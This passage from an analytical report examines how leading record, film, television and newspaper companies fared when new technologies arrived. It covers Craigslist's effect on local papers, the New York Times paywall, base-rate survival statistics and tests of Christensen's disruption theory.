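The television groups also had more to lose than the record labels. By 2008 the labels' CD business was collapsing, so a service that paid anything for music was an improvement, while cable was still growing and worth protecting. Hulu was the video service most like Spotify. NBC Universal and News Corporation announced it in 2007, and Disney joined in 2009. It put several networks' shows in one place, but its owners held back programs to avoid hurting cable and twice tried to sell it. A joint service with every group's shows might have kept more of the audience, though cable would probably have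 shrunk faster and antitrust regulators might have objected.

The case of Sony Pictures suggests that the cable business mattered more than the lack of rights. Sony Pictures had few American cable channels to protect and never built a large general streaming service. It sold films and series to whoever paid most, and from 2022 Netflix had the first US streaming rights to the studio's new films. Sony Pictures avoided the multibillion-dollar losses of 2022 and still belongs to Sony. This is only one case, and a studio owned by a large electronics company faces less pressure from investors than a standalone one.

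Film rights kept their value. Time Warner's library passed to AT&T, then Warner Bros. Discovery, then Skydance within about eight years, and buyers competed for it in 2026. Disney's old films and characters helped it sign up subscribers quickly when it finally launched its own streaming service.

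## Social platforms, online advertising and the newspapers

Record companies and film studios could keep selling old songs and films while new technologies disrupted the rest of their business. Newspapers couldn't do the same, because hardly anyone pays to read old newspapers, and copyright protects the wording of a news story but not the facts in it. A newspaper's most valuable product was access to the people of its town, which it sold to advertisers.

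American newspapers earned $49 billion from advertisers and $11 billion from readers in 2000, according to *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2021). Classified advertisements, the short notices for jobs, apartments and used cars, brought in 40% of the advertising money, nearly twice what readers paid. Most of the rest came from display advertising, the larger notices from shops and brands that run alongside articles.

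Readers got the car ads, the crossword, the sports results and a report on the city council in one bundle, for far less than it cost to produce. Advertisers didn't care about the council, but their money paid the reporter who covered it. Many towns had only one daily, and radio could not carry a page of classifieds, so advertisers had few alternatives. *The Rise of a New Media Baron* (Abernathy, 2016) reports profit margins of 20% and even 40% at such papers, which chains typically bought for 13 times their yearly earnings. Margins were lower for whole companies. In 2004, the eight largest listed ones averaged a net profit of 10.7% of sales, and Gannett made 17.8%, according to Newsosaur's *Newspapering by the numbers* (2005).

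### Craigslist, city by city

Craig Newmark started Craigslist in San Francisco in 1995 as a site for classified ads, almost all of them free. It served only the Bay Area until 2000, then spread to 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued Newmark because he cared so little about profit.

Craigslist's slow expansion gave economists something close to an experiment, because it reached some cities years before others, while broadband and recessions affected newspapers everywhere. If papers in cities with a new site cut 10% of their jobs while similar papers elsewhere cut 4%, for example, the estimated effect of Craigslist would be the difference, 6 percentage points. The comparison works only if Craigslist did not pick cities where the papers were already failing. Djourelova and colleagues found that, after allowing for population and internet access, the year a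 site opened was unrelated to the local paper's staff, circulation or reliance on classifieds.

In *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* (2013), Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu used Craigslist's expansion to study newspaper prices. They compared newspapers that employed a classified-ad manager, a sign that they relied on classifieds, with newspapers that did not. In *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, Seamans reports that classified rates fell by 20.7% at the newspapers that relied on classifieds. Subscription prices rose by 3.3%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display ad rates fell by 3.1%.

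The changes in subscriptions and display ads follow from the bundle. A newspaper keeps its subscription price low because each extra reader makes its ads worth more. When classifieds bring in less, an extra reader is worth less, so the newspaper raises its price. It then loses some readers, and its display ads reach fewer people. Prices rose 3.3% and readership fell 4.4%, which left subscription revenue about 1% lower.

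Djourelova and colleagues followed more than 1,500 dailies from 1995 to 2010, excluding the three national papers. After Craigslist arrived, the average paper lost about 1.2 jobs, or 6%. Papers with a classified manager lost 14%. The published version (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025) reports the staffing result only for papers that relied on classifieds. The data come from yearbooks that list about 20 positions per paper, so they probably track editors and managers better than reporters.

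Craigslist carried no news, but it took away money that paid for reporting, and the resulting cuts fell heavily on editors who covered politics. In a database of articles from over 800 papers, mentions of local members of Congress dropped by about 30% after Craigslist arrived, while mentions of national party leaders did not. Coverage of sports and crime held up. Circulation also fell, among people interested in news rather than people who had bought the paper for its classifieds, and these readers did not turn to online news, radio or television instead. Craigslist's arrival did not change election turnout, but it led more people to vote for one party across the ballot and helped ideologically extreme candidates.

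These studies measure only the effect of Craigslist, which caused a small part of the newspapers' losses. Seamans and Zhu estimate that Craigslist saved classified advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007, or about $600 million a year. In 2000, newspapers had earned nearly $20 billion from classifieds. Job boards and car sites took much of the rest, but their effect can't be measured this way because they opened to the whole country at once, which left no city without them for comparison.

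### Google, Facebook and the display ads

A furniture shop that wanted customers in Cleveland used to buy space in a Cleveland paper. Google let the shop reach people who were searching for a sofa, and Facebook let it target women aged 30 to 45 who lived nearby and had just moved house. Neither company had to produce articles to sell these ads. Newspapers sold advertising on their websites too, but they competed with every other page on the internet, so prices were low.

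American newspapers lost nearly half their advertising revenue before social platforms became large sellers of advertising. Newspaper advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2000 to $26 billion in 2010. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and in 2010 it sold less than $2 billion of advertising worldwide. Online classifieds, search advertising and the recession of 2008 and 2009 account for nearly all of that decline. Facebook mattered more in the next decade. By the Pew Research Center's estimate, newspaper advertising brought in $9.8 billion in 2022, 80% less than in 2000 before adjusting for inflation, and since 2020 readers have paid newspapers more than advertisers have.

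Facebook's contribution to the later loss is much less certain than the effect of Craigslist. Facebook opened to everyone at the same time, so there is no group of cities without it for comparison.

### Publishers that depended on the feed

Facebook also came between newspapers and their readers. A paper's editors decide what subscribers see on the front page, but the platform's ranking system determines which articles people see in a social feed, and they may not notice which paper an article came from.

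Some entrants built their whole business on this. BuzzFeed made lists, quizzes and videos that people wanted to share, and used the income to hire reporters for BuzzFeed News, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021. Vice, a Canadian magazine that became a youth media company, was valued at $5.7 billion in 2017. These companies had no presses or delivery trucks to pay for, and for a few years many newspaper executives envied them.

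In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts from friends and family over those from publishers. LittleThings, a site that published cheerful stories, closed within weeks and said it had lost about three-quarters of its unpaid traffic. BuzzFeed laid off 15% of its staff a year later and closed BuzzFeed News in April 2023. Vice filed for bankruptcy the next month, and its lenders took it over for $350 million.

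The feed change explains the failure of LittleThings better than it explains those of BuzzFeed News and Vice. BuzzFeed News had never made a profit, and Vice had borrowed heavily and also depended on television and sponsored videos. Still, all three relied on another company for their audience. They were entrants, so they don't belong in the count of incumbents, but their history shows that a newcomer could win the old papers' readers and still not earn enough from them to support itself.

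### The ten largest companies of 2005

*Large newspaper companies, ranked by Newsroom Diversity Index* (Dedman and Doig, 2005) lists each company's weekday circulation for a study of who worked in newsrooms. Sorting its table by circulation gives the ten largest companies at the start of the 15-year period, which ends in December 2020.

| Company | Weekday circulation, 2005 (millions) | What happened by the end of 2020 | Outcome | Since then |
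|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gannett | 7.4 | New Media bought it in 2019 and took its name | Absorbed | Renamed USA Today Co. in 2025 |
| Knight Ridder | 3.6 | McClatchy bought it in 2006 and resold 12 of its 32 papers | Displaced | Papers still divided among several owners |
| Tribune | 3.2 | Buyout in 2007, bankruptcy in 2008, then owned by its creditors | Absorbed | Alden, a hedge fund, bought it in 2021 |
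| Advance | 2.7 | Same family | Independent survivor | Stopped printing its largest paper, the *Star-Ledger*, in 2025 |
| New York Times | 2.3 | Same family, sold its other papers | Independent survivor | Independent |
| Dow Jones | 2.1 | News Corporation bought it in 2007 | Absorbed | Part of News Corp |
| Hearst | 1.7 | Same family trust | Independent survivor | Bought the *Dallas Morning News* in 2025 |
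| MediaNews | 1.7 | Lenders took over in 2010, Alden later gained control | Absorbed | Alden |
| McClatchy | 1.4 | Bankrupt in February 2020, sold to the hedge fund Chatham in September | Absorbed | Chatham |
| Scripps | 1.3 | Closed its largest paper in 2009 and spun off the rest in 2015 | Displaced | Runs television stations |

Three of the ten were independent survivors, five were absorbed and two were displaced. Like EMI, Knight Ridder counts as displaced because several buyers divided it up. Scripps counts as displaced because its remaining papers were probably too small to rank among the leaders by the time they joined Gannett. A looser rule would count both companies as absorbed.

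The number of survivors also depends on which companies are listed. Abernathy's ranking for 2004 leaves out the three national papers, so Journal Register and Media General replace Dow Jones and the New York Times Company. Journal Register went bankrupt in 2009 and Media General sold its papers in 2012, so only two of her ten stayed independent. Counting Lee Enterprises and Pulitzer as one company would instead have given four survivors. Lee was completing a $1.46 billion purchase of Pulitzer in 2005, according to Dirks Van Essen's *Year-End 2005*. The combined company would have ranked seventh and pushed out Scripps, and Lee was still independent in 2020. McClatchy would also have survived if the period had ended in June 2020 instead of December.

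Even four or five survivors would be a poor result by the newspaper industry's historical standards. Dirks Van Essen's *1978 vs 2008* reports that by 2008, buyers had acquired ten of the 25 largest newspaper companies of 1978. That is 40% in thirty years, including some bad years, compared with 70% in fifteen years.

Four of the seven companies that lost their independence had done so by 2010, before Facebook sold much advertising. Falling classified revenue weakened them, and their shareholders and lenders decided the timing. Three hedge funds that owned shares in Knight Ridder acted together to force its sale. At about the same time, a Morgan Stanley fund challenged the New York Times Company's two classes of shares, which let the Ochs-Sulzberger family control the board with a small part of the equity. The fund failed to change this structure and sold its stake in 2007.

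Family control let owners wait, but not all of them wanted to. The Bancroft family, which controlled Dow Jones through special voting shares, accepted $5 billion from Rupert Murdoch. The McClatchy family also had such shares, but its company had paid $4.5 billion for Knight Ridder and taken on its debt. The Pew Research Center found that the papers McClatchy acquired lost 4.6% of their circulation in 2006, compared with 3.6% at those it already owned. Chatham bought the whole company for $312 million in 2020.

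In mid-2005 the investment firm Fortress bought Liberty Group Publishing, which owned many small-town papers, most with a circulation under 10,000. Fortress renamed it GateHouse, took it through bankruptcy in 2013 and set up New Media to own it. New Media then bought other chains as their prices fell, and eventually acquired Gannett. By April 2021 the merged company, under the Gannett name, owned 260 dailies, according to Harvard (2021). Abernathy found that investment firms owned 20% of the papers held by the 25 largest companies in 2004, and 47% ten years later. The new owners cut staff, shared printing and editing between papers, and spent most of the savings on debts, fees and dividends.

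### An Italian publisher that experimented early

*Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) examines how one incumbent, GEDI, tried to adapt. GEDI owned 13 local papers, several radio stations and *La Repubblica*, one of Italy's leading dailies. The study covers 1995 to 2017 and draws on 46 interviews, most with GEDI staff.

Cozzolino and colleagues separate the arrival of the internet from the later arrival of companies like Google and Facebook. In the first period, GEDI treated the web as an opportunity and experimented alone. Its newspaper *La Repubblica* covered the 1996 election live online and set up a web newsroom with three journalists the next year. *Corriere della Sera*, the paper's main competitor, did not write for the web until 2001. GEDI also started an internet portal with 100 employees and a platform on which about 4,200 schools published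 their own newspapers.

One of GEDI's experiments, in 1997, was a personalized news service that a company strategist later described as essentially Facebook. It failed, partly because an expensive partnership with Microsoft left the company little room for trial and error. Then the dot-com crash stopped GEDI from listing its portal on the stock market. The company went back to print for several years, replaced its black-and-white presses with color ones, and sold books and films alongside the paper. Competitors could not offer advertisers color until 2006, so this investment in the old business paid well.

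From about 2006, GEDI saw the platforms as a threat and looked for partners. It launched an Italian edition of the *Huffington Post* with the site's American owner in 2012, bought a film website, and in 2016 merged with the publisher of *La Stampa*. Google took about 60% of Italian online advertising by 2013.

Cozzolino and colleagues consider GEDI a success because it stayed profitable and its rivals did not. They credit its willingness to experiment, but GEDI's financial accounts offer modest support for this. In 2016 the *Huffington Post* venture made €120,000 on revenue of just under €2 million, while the whole group made €11.9 million on revenue of €705 million, a margin of less than 2%. New online ventures were therefore still tiny beside the newspapers. Cozzolino and colleagues chose GEDI because it was an unusually fast adopter, so the case can't show how often fast adoption works.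 Exor, the Agnelli family's holding company, took control of GEDI in 2020 and was negotiating to sell it by late 2025.

### How the Times came to live on subscriptions

In January 2009 the New York Times Company was so short of cash that it borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at 14% interest. It then sold part of its new headquarters and rented it back. Over the next few years it sold its regional papers, the website About.com and the *Boston Globe*. The *Globe* sold for $70 million, twenty years after the company had bought it for $1.1 billion. The sales left the company much smaller, but with one strong brand and little debt.

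In March 2011 The New York Times started to charge for its website. It had earlier put only its columnists behind a paywall, but dropped that in 2007 because it drove away too many readers. The new system let anyone read 20 articles a month for free and charged about $15 every four weeks for more. Occasional visitors from Google or Facebook could still read articles and see the ads, while regular readers, who were the most likely to pay, reached the limit. The company had about 390,000 digital subscribers by the end of the year and one million by 2015. Donald Trump's election brought in many more.

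After that the Times rebuilt the bundle. It sold its crossword and recipes as separate subscriptions, bought the product-review site Wirecutter in 2016, and in 2022 bought the word game Wordle and, for $550 million, the sports site The Athletic. It then offered them all in one package. Like the old classified pages, these products give people who don't much care about foreign news a reason to pay for it, but the money now comes from readers rather than from advertisers.

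The New York Times added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and now has 13.76 million subscribers in all (Owen, 2026, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*). Digital subscriptions brought in $421 million that quarter, 14.6% more than a year earlier, according to the Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026). The Polish trade site Press.pl (2026) gives total revenue of $768.5 million, so digital subscriptions now supply more than half. The company's shares had fallen 7.5% in August, when it warned that growth in subscription revenue would slow (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Down 7.5% After Warning Subscription Revenue Will Slow*).

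### Why local papers can't copy it

A local paper has too few potential subscribers. The Times earns about $10 per digital subscriber every four weeks, or $129 a year. Its subscribers, some of whom live abroad, equal about one in ten American households. If a paper in a metropolitan area of a million households did equally well, it would have 100,000 subscribers and earn about $13 million a year from them. In 2000, American newspapers took in about $570 per household, or $570 million for an area of that size. The city's papers shared that sum with the national ones and paid for printing and delivery out of it, but the gap is still very large.

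The Times can also spread the cost of an investigation, a recipe or a game over 13 million people. A city paper has to pay its council reporter from subscriptions in one city, because few people elsewhere want to read her coverage. The *Boston Globe*, one of the most successful regional papers online, has more than 200,000 digital subscribers and charges much more than the Times does on average. Gannett had about two million digital subscribers at the end of 2023, spread across some 200 dailies, or roughly 10,000 each.

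Papers with a national or international readership have done better. The *Wall Street Journal* has several million digital subscribers, and the *Financial Times* has over a million. But the *Washington Post* reportedly lost about $100 million in 2024 despite a famous name, a national audience and a billionaire owner, Jeff Bezos. More than 200,000 subscribers cancelled that fall after Bezos stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate.

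Most American newspapers are much smaller than any of these. The Courier-Herald, a local paper in Washington State, summarizes the 2025 count by Northwestern University's Medill School. Nearly 3,500 newspapers, or 39%, had closed since 2005, and 5,428 were left. Newspaper jobs had fallen by three-quarters, from 365,460 to about 91,500. (Fortune (2025) gives 4,490 remaining papers from the same report, probably because that figure leaves out the dailies.)

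Newspaper closures have since sped up. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that nearly three papers a week closed over the past year. The number of counties with no local news source rose by 26, to 238, the largest increase in at least five years. Publishers' online audiences are also shrinking, according to Editor & Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026), and AI answers in search results are one likely reason.

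Djourelova and colleagues found no sign that Craigslist had caused any newspapers to close by 2010. Newspapers first responded to the loss of advertising by cutting staff, and many stayed open for years with fewer reporters and readers. In June 2026 Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen papers in Illinois, including the one in Anna. Five counties in southern Illinois, a stretch of 130 miles, now have almost no local journalism.

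## How often established firms survived

The table totals the outcomes of the 52 cases, from radio to social platforms, in which a leading media firm faced a new technology and the full fifteen years have since passed. The radio networks that faced television have their own row because television came a generation after radio reached the record companies. The music streaming row leaves out Warner Music and EMI because the file-sharing row already includes Warner's sale and EMI's breakup.

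| Episode | Start | Firms | Independent survivors | Absorbed | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio: record companies | 1922 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Television: radio networks | 1948 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tape: record companies and film studios | 1980 | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| File sharing: record companies and record shops | 1999 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Online ads and social platforms: newspaper companies | 2005 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
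| Streaming: film and television groups, Blockbuster | 2007 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Streaming: record companies | 2008 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 52 | 14 | 24 | 14 |

Of the 52 established firms, 14 (27%) survived if survival means staying independent, and 38 (73%) survived if it means that the business stayed among the leaders under any owner. The second rate is much higher because absorption was the most common outcome.

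The choice of base rate matters a good deal to the pension fund considering a stake in a record company. The fund's analyst gave the company an 80% chance of staying on top, and her forecasts deserved a weight of 0.3. Starting from 27%, her adjusted estimate is 27 + 0.3 × (80 − 27), or 43%. Starting from 73%, it is 75%. She needs to decide which outcome the fund is worried about before she looks up the base rate.

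Some firms were hard to classify. A strict coder would count EMI and PolyGram as having changed hands around 1980 and CBS as having lost its independence when it merged with Viacom, and would use the newspaper list that omits the national papers. That leaves 10 independent survivors, or 19%. A lenient coder would count Viacom and News Corporation as survivors because their controlling families stayed in charge of large companies, and Universal because Vivendi gave most of it to Vivendi's shareholders. Adding Lee Enterprises to the newspaper list brings the total to 18, or 35%.

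The choice of firms affects the broad rate more than the narrow one. Five of the 52 firms were retailers that sold other companies' works (four record-shop chains and Blockbuster), and four of those five count as displaced. Without the five retailers, the narrow rate (independent survival) stays almost the same, at 28%, but the broad rate rises to 79%.

### How much 52 firms can show

Small counts are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose an episode had five leading firms and three of them survived. The survival rate is 60%, and the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives a range from 17% to 103%, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson interval avoids this problem by asking which true rates would make the observed count unsurprising. For *k* survivors among *n* firms, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

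[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With three survivors out of five, the limits are about 23% and 88%, so the result could come from an industry where most leaders fall or one where nearly all of them last. The differences between the rows of the table therefore deserve little weight. For example, independent survival was 20% in the tape episode and 30% among the newspapers, but one more survivor among the 15 tape-era firms would have closed most of that gap.

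For all 52 firms, the interval is 17% to 40% for independent survival and 60% to 83% for the broad rate. Both intervals are too narrow because firms in the same episode faced the same technology and customers, and often had the same bankers.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If *n* firms fall into groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two firms in the same group, the firms carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

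effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, firms in a group survive or fail independently and all *n* count. If ρ is 1, they all survive or fail together and each group counts as one case. Thirty firms in groups of six, with a ρ of 0.5, count as 30 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 9, independent cases.

Comparing the differences between the table's rows with the differences within them gives an estimate of ρ, the correlation between firms in the same row. The estimate is zero for independent survival, since the rows differ no more than chance would make them, and about 0.06 for the broad rate. But seven rows are far too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and it would be odd if a shared technology had no shared effect, so a cautious forecaster might assume 0.2. Most of the firms are in the larger rows, so the right group size is nearly 10, and the 52 firms then carry as much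 information as about 19 unrelated firms. The interval widens to 12–49% for independent survival and 51–88% for the broad rate.

The rows are not independent either, because the same businesses recur. Victor's record business appears under its own name in 1922, as RCA in 1980, inside BMG in 1999 and inside Sony in 2008. The Warner, Universal, Fox, Paramount and Disney studios all appear in 1980 and again, with their parent companies, in 2007. The later rows therefore cover a small set of businesses that had already survived an earlier disruption. This matters little for a forecast about today's majors, which are the same businesses, but it makes the table a poor guide to media firms in general.

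Some of the shared bad luck also had nothing to do with technology. The periods for file sharing, newspapers and streaming all include the recession of 2008 and 2009, and Terra Firma's purchase of EMI and the buyout of the Tribune newspapers both relied on the easy credit of 2007. A sounder banking system in those years might have changed several codes at once.

### Ordinary company mortality

Companies disappear all the time, so a survival rate of 27% doesn't by itself show that new media are dangerous. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) measured how fast they disappear, using more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company counted as dead once it stopped reporting sales. The death rate was roughly constant, so a company that had been listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the following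 year as one that had been listed for ten.

A constant death rate means that companies have a half-life, the time it takes for half of them to die. Daepp and colleagues put it at about ten years in every sector. At that rate, the share of companies left after 15 years is 0.5 to the power 15/10, or 35%. The estimated half-life depends on the statistical method. Their lowest estimate, seven years, is too short because it leaves out the companies that were still alive when the data ended. Their highest, almost 12 years, would leave 42% of companies after 15 years.

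The 27% for media leaders is lower than either figure, but it has a margin of at least ten points on each side. So the table doesn't establish that leading media firms lost their independence more often than listed companies usually do. Nor is absorption peculiar to media. Mergers and acquisitions were the largest cause of death in the study, at 45%, while bankruptcy and liquidation together made up only 8%. Of every 100 listed companies, then, about 65 would be gone after 15 years, some 29 of them through a merger and about 5 through bankruptcy or liquidation. (Most of the others left the stock market or fall under "other".)

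The comparison is rough because the two counts define survival differently. Scripps spun off its newspapers and now runs television stations, so Daepp and colleagues would count it as surviving, while the table lists it as displaced. Under the table's stricter definition, the 35% survival rate for ordinary companies would be lower, and the media leaders would look better.

Daepp and colleagues also found, however, that companies that were larger when they entered the data lived longer, and the typical listed company is far smaller than Time Warner or Gannett. A giant has few possible buyers, and regulators may block a sale to them, as they did when EMI wanted to merge with Warner and then with BMG. It can also borrow more easily to get through a bad year. The ordinary survival rate for giants is therefore probably well above 35%, though the study doesn't measure how far above.

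Of the largest newspaper companies in 1978, as listed by Dirks Van Essen, 60% were left after thirty years. At a constant rate, that means 77% after fifteen years, compared with 30% for the newspaper leaders of 2005. The 2005 leaders survived at about the same rate as listed companies in general but at a much lower rate than large newspaper companies a generation earlier, which is the fairer comparison. If large record companies and studios were as durable as those earlier newspaper companies in periods without disruption, new technology also ended the independence of many of them. That would be hard to check because such periods have been rare in both industries.

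### Christensen's theory of disruption

The best-known account of why leading firms fall to newcomers is much gloomier than the table. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, based it on a study of disk-drive makers and published it in *The Innovator's Dilemma* in 1997. He and three co-authors restated it in *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018).

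Christensen's theory starts with a well-run company that improves its product every year in the ways its best customers care about, which he calls *sustaining innovation*. The product gets better faster than most people's needs grow, so customers at the bottom of the market end up paying for more than they use. An entrant then offers a *disruptive innovation*, a product that is worse by the usual measure but smaller, cheaper or more convenient. The leader could copy it but doesn't, because the market is small, the margins are thin and its best customers aren't interested. The entrant's product keeps improving, and by the time it is good enough for the leader's main customers, it is too late for the leader to catch up.

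Christensen later added a second route to disruption, in which the entrant starts with people who had not been buying. Sony, for example, sold transistor radios to teenagers while RCA was putting transistors into products for its existing customers. He also came to see disruption as relative, meaning that the same technology could disrupt one firm and help another. The internet helped mail-order retailers do what they already did but hurt retailers with shops. Music downloads hurt the labels much less than the record shops.

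Christensen wrote that disruptors displace the leaders "nearly every time", which is a claim about a base rate. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation*. They took all 77 examples from Christensen's first two books on the subject and interviewed experts on each, mostly academics and historians. To avoid prompting them, they didn't mention disruption until the end of the interview. They asked whether four parts of the theory had held, and Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* lists the counts:

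| Part of the theory | Cases where it held, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Leaders were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Leaders could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Leaders floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

The theory as a whole therefore fitted 9% of its own examples. Of its parts, the claim that customers were getting more than they needed fitted the fewest examples. A doctor interviewed by King and Baatartogtokh questioned whether surgery could have exceeded patients' needs before endoscopy was introduced, since it still carried a risk of death.

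The row about floundering matters most for a base rate. In 29 of the 77 cases (38%), the new technology did not displace the incumbents. Some incumbents used it, and others continued alongside it in a different part of the market.

The remaining 62% still overstates the danger, because Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor chose the cases to illustrate disruption. Suppose leaders face new technology in 100 industries and fall in 30 of them. An author collecting examples for a book about falling leaders might remember 24 of the 30 but only 14 of the other 70. Fallen leaders would then make up 24 of his 38 examples, or 63%, when the true rate is 30%. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, makes the same point about the sample and adds that "floundered" meant only the loss of substantial market share. Under that definition, many newspaper companies that the table codes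 as independent survivors would have floundered.

The economist Joshua Gans, who writes for Digitopoly, thinks the test was too literal. He argues that the theory is about well-managed firms, so the 24 cases without steady improvement should be excluded, and that overshooting is a side issue. He would ask how often the leaders in the other 53 cases suffered a blow from which they never recovered. The published counts don't show this. Leaders floundered in 24 to 48 of the 53 cases, depending on how the cases overlap, and nobody asked the experts whether those leaders recovered.

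Christensen's defenders object more strongly. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, written with Bienenstock and Zuckerman, Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere argues that the theory has more than four parts, that more than 40 articles had already tested it, and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. He is right that one expert per case doesn't show how much experts disagree. But only 7 cases matched the theory, and for a majority to match, the experts would have to be wrong about dozens of cases, mostly in the same direction.

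An earlier critic, the historian Jill Lepore, had accused Christensen of distorting the disk-drive evidence. Raynor replied in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples* that she was attacking a caricature of the theory.

Christensen and colleagues also argue that disruption theory can predict outcomes. In 2004 Christensen and others forecast whether upstarts would unseat the leaders in six industries, and four of the forecasts matched what happened later. With so few forecasts, the Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 30% to 90%. In another test, business students guessed which of 48 ventures at the chipmaker Intel had survived. They did no better than the base rate of about 10% until they had a short lesson in disruption theory, after which they improved. But there were few students, and predicting whether a small venture inside Intel will survive is different from predicting whether an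 industry leader will fall.

A leader's survival also doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because Christensen came to accept that incumbents can protect themselves by setting up a separate business unit. One of his supporting cases is a newspaper that launched its website as a separate venture and kept its lead in the move online. This may be good advice, but it makes a count of survivors harder to use as evidence against the theory.

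King and Baatartogtokh offer a simpler explanation for some of the 77 cases. New opportunities attract many firms, most of them newcomers. If five incumbents and 95 startups each have a one in twenty chance of building a successful online business, five firms will succeed on average. When five do, at least four will nearly always be startups, and an observer might wrongly conclude that incumbents are worse at new technology. King and Baatartogtokh think this effect played a part in at least 30% of the cases, and growing economies of scale in at least 40%.

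### Studies that did not pick their cases

One way to avoid hand-picked examples is to list every technology in a market, including those that failed. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) did this for seven markets, including lighting, computer memory, painkillers and music recording. It found 36 technologies based on different scientific principles and followed them for between 53 and 127 years. It separately recorded cases where a new technology beat the old one on the main measure of performance, such as a lamp's brightness or efficiency, and cases where a firm using the new technology overtook the market leader in sales.

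Of the 36 technologies, 16 neither beat the old technology nor unseated the leading firm, 12 beat the old technology while the leading firm stayed in front, and eight did both. So a new technology unseated the leading firm 22% of the time, and 40% of the time if it beat the old one. The 40% figure is the closer match for the media episodes, since the table contains only technologies that caught on and omits, for example, digital audio tape, which hardly anybody bought. However, Sood and Tellis counted only the top firm in each market, so their figures would miss a leader that was sold to a rival but kept its market share.

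Unknown startups rarely unseated leaders with cheap, inferior products in the data. Entrants with a technology that started out worse caused two of the eight changes of leader, and only 12% of the technologies that started out worse were also cheaper. Firms already in the market introduced about half of the new technologies and were more likely than entrants to unseat the leader with them. Many of these firms were small or medium-sized, though, and would not count as incumbents in this report, where the word means a market leader.

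In *The Incumbent's Curse*, Chandy and Tellis (2000) asked a related question about who introduces radical new products. They searched more than 250 books and 500 articles on consumer durables and office products, and had three experts rate each innovation on how new its technology was and how much it improved on its predecessor. Companies that already sold the previous generation of product introduced 47% of the 53 innovations rated radical, a large share given how few such companies there are in any market.

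The average combines the period before the Second World War, when outsiders introduced 73% of the radical innovations, with the period after it, when established companies introduced 74%. Chandy and Tellis suggest that this changed because large firms had learned to organize themselves into smaller, competing divisions, and because newer technologies required more money and expertise. The postwar figure is based on only 23 innovations, about 17 of them from established companies, so its Wilson interval is 54% to 87%.

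The media episodes show a different pattern from Chandy and Tellis's result. Some of the earlier technologies came from companies already in the business. RCA, the owner of NBC, led the launch of television in the United States, and Philips, a co-owner of PolyGram, had invented the cassette. But Napster, Spotify, Netflix, Craigslist and Facebook all came from outside the industries they disrupted, probably because they were online services built on software, which record companies and newspapers had little experience of making. Chandy and Tellis's result is encouraging for incumbents that run their own laboratories, but it is weak evidence about publishers that buy their printing presses rather than develop them.

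Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, in *Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation*, studied customers instead of firms. In their model, unusually, the rate at which people give up an old technology can differ from the rate at which they take up a new one. If people take up the new one quickly but give up the old one slowly, both can sell for years. They fitted the model to seven pairs of technologies across 105 countries and to sales of three more pairs across 40 countries. They found that leading firms often fell when a new technology took off, but some survived and others declined slowly.

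Three of the model's customer groups matter most for an incumbent. Switchers replace the old product with the new one, dual users keep both, and leapfroggers never owned the old product and start with the new one. In *Riding out the wave of disruption*, Palmquist quotes the researchers' summary that leapfroggers are "an opportunity loss for incumbents, but switchers are a real loss". Early in the life of a new technology, leapfroggers tend to dominate in poorer countries and dual users in richer ones.

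This distinction explains some of the media outcomes fairly well. Few Indians outside the cities could afford records before cassettes arrived, so many of the people who bought tapes from T-Series must have been leapfroggers. The Gramophone Company of India lost most of its market share partly because the market grew beyond its existing customers. American television viewers behaved more like dual users. Many households kept cable for years after they subscribed to Netflix, which gave channel owners a long time to adapt and delayed some of the damage. CBS was still an independent survivor when its fifteen-year period ended in January 2022, but by August 2025 it belonged to Skydance.

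## Which assets protected established firms, and why

Leading firms in the same industry often fared differently when the same technology arrived. In 1986 the economist David Teece proposed an explanation that much later research builds on. He argued that when an invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce assets needed to sell it, which the inventor may not own.

### Teece's argument

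Teece's main example is EMI, a British record company that also had a research laboratory. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the 1986 paper, he recounts that EMI introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Hospitals that bought one needed training and servicing, which EMI was not equipped to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and could copy the scanner's main features once it was on the market. By 1978 EMI had lost its lead. In 1979 one of its engineers shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the failure of the scanner business forced the company to merge with Thorn. EMI is a borderline case among the tape-era firms because of this merger, which tape did not cause.

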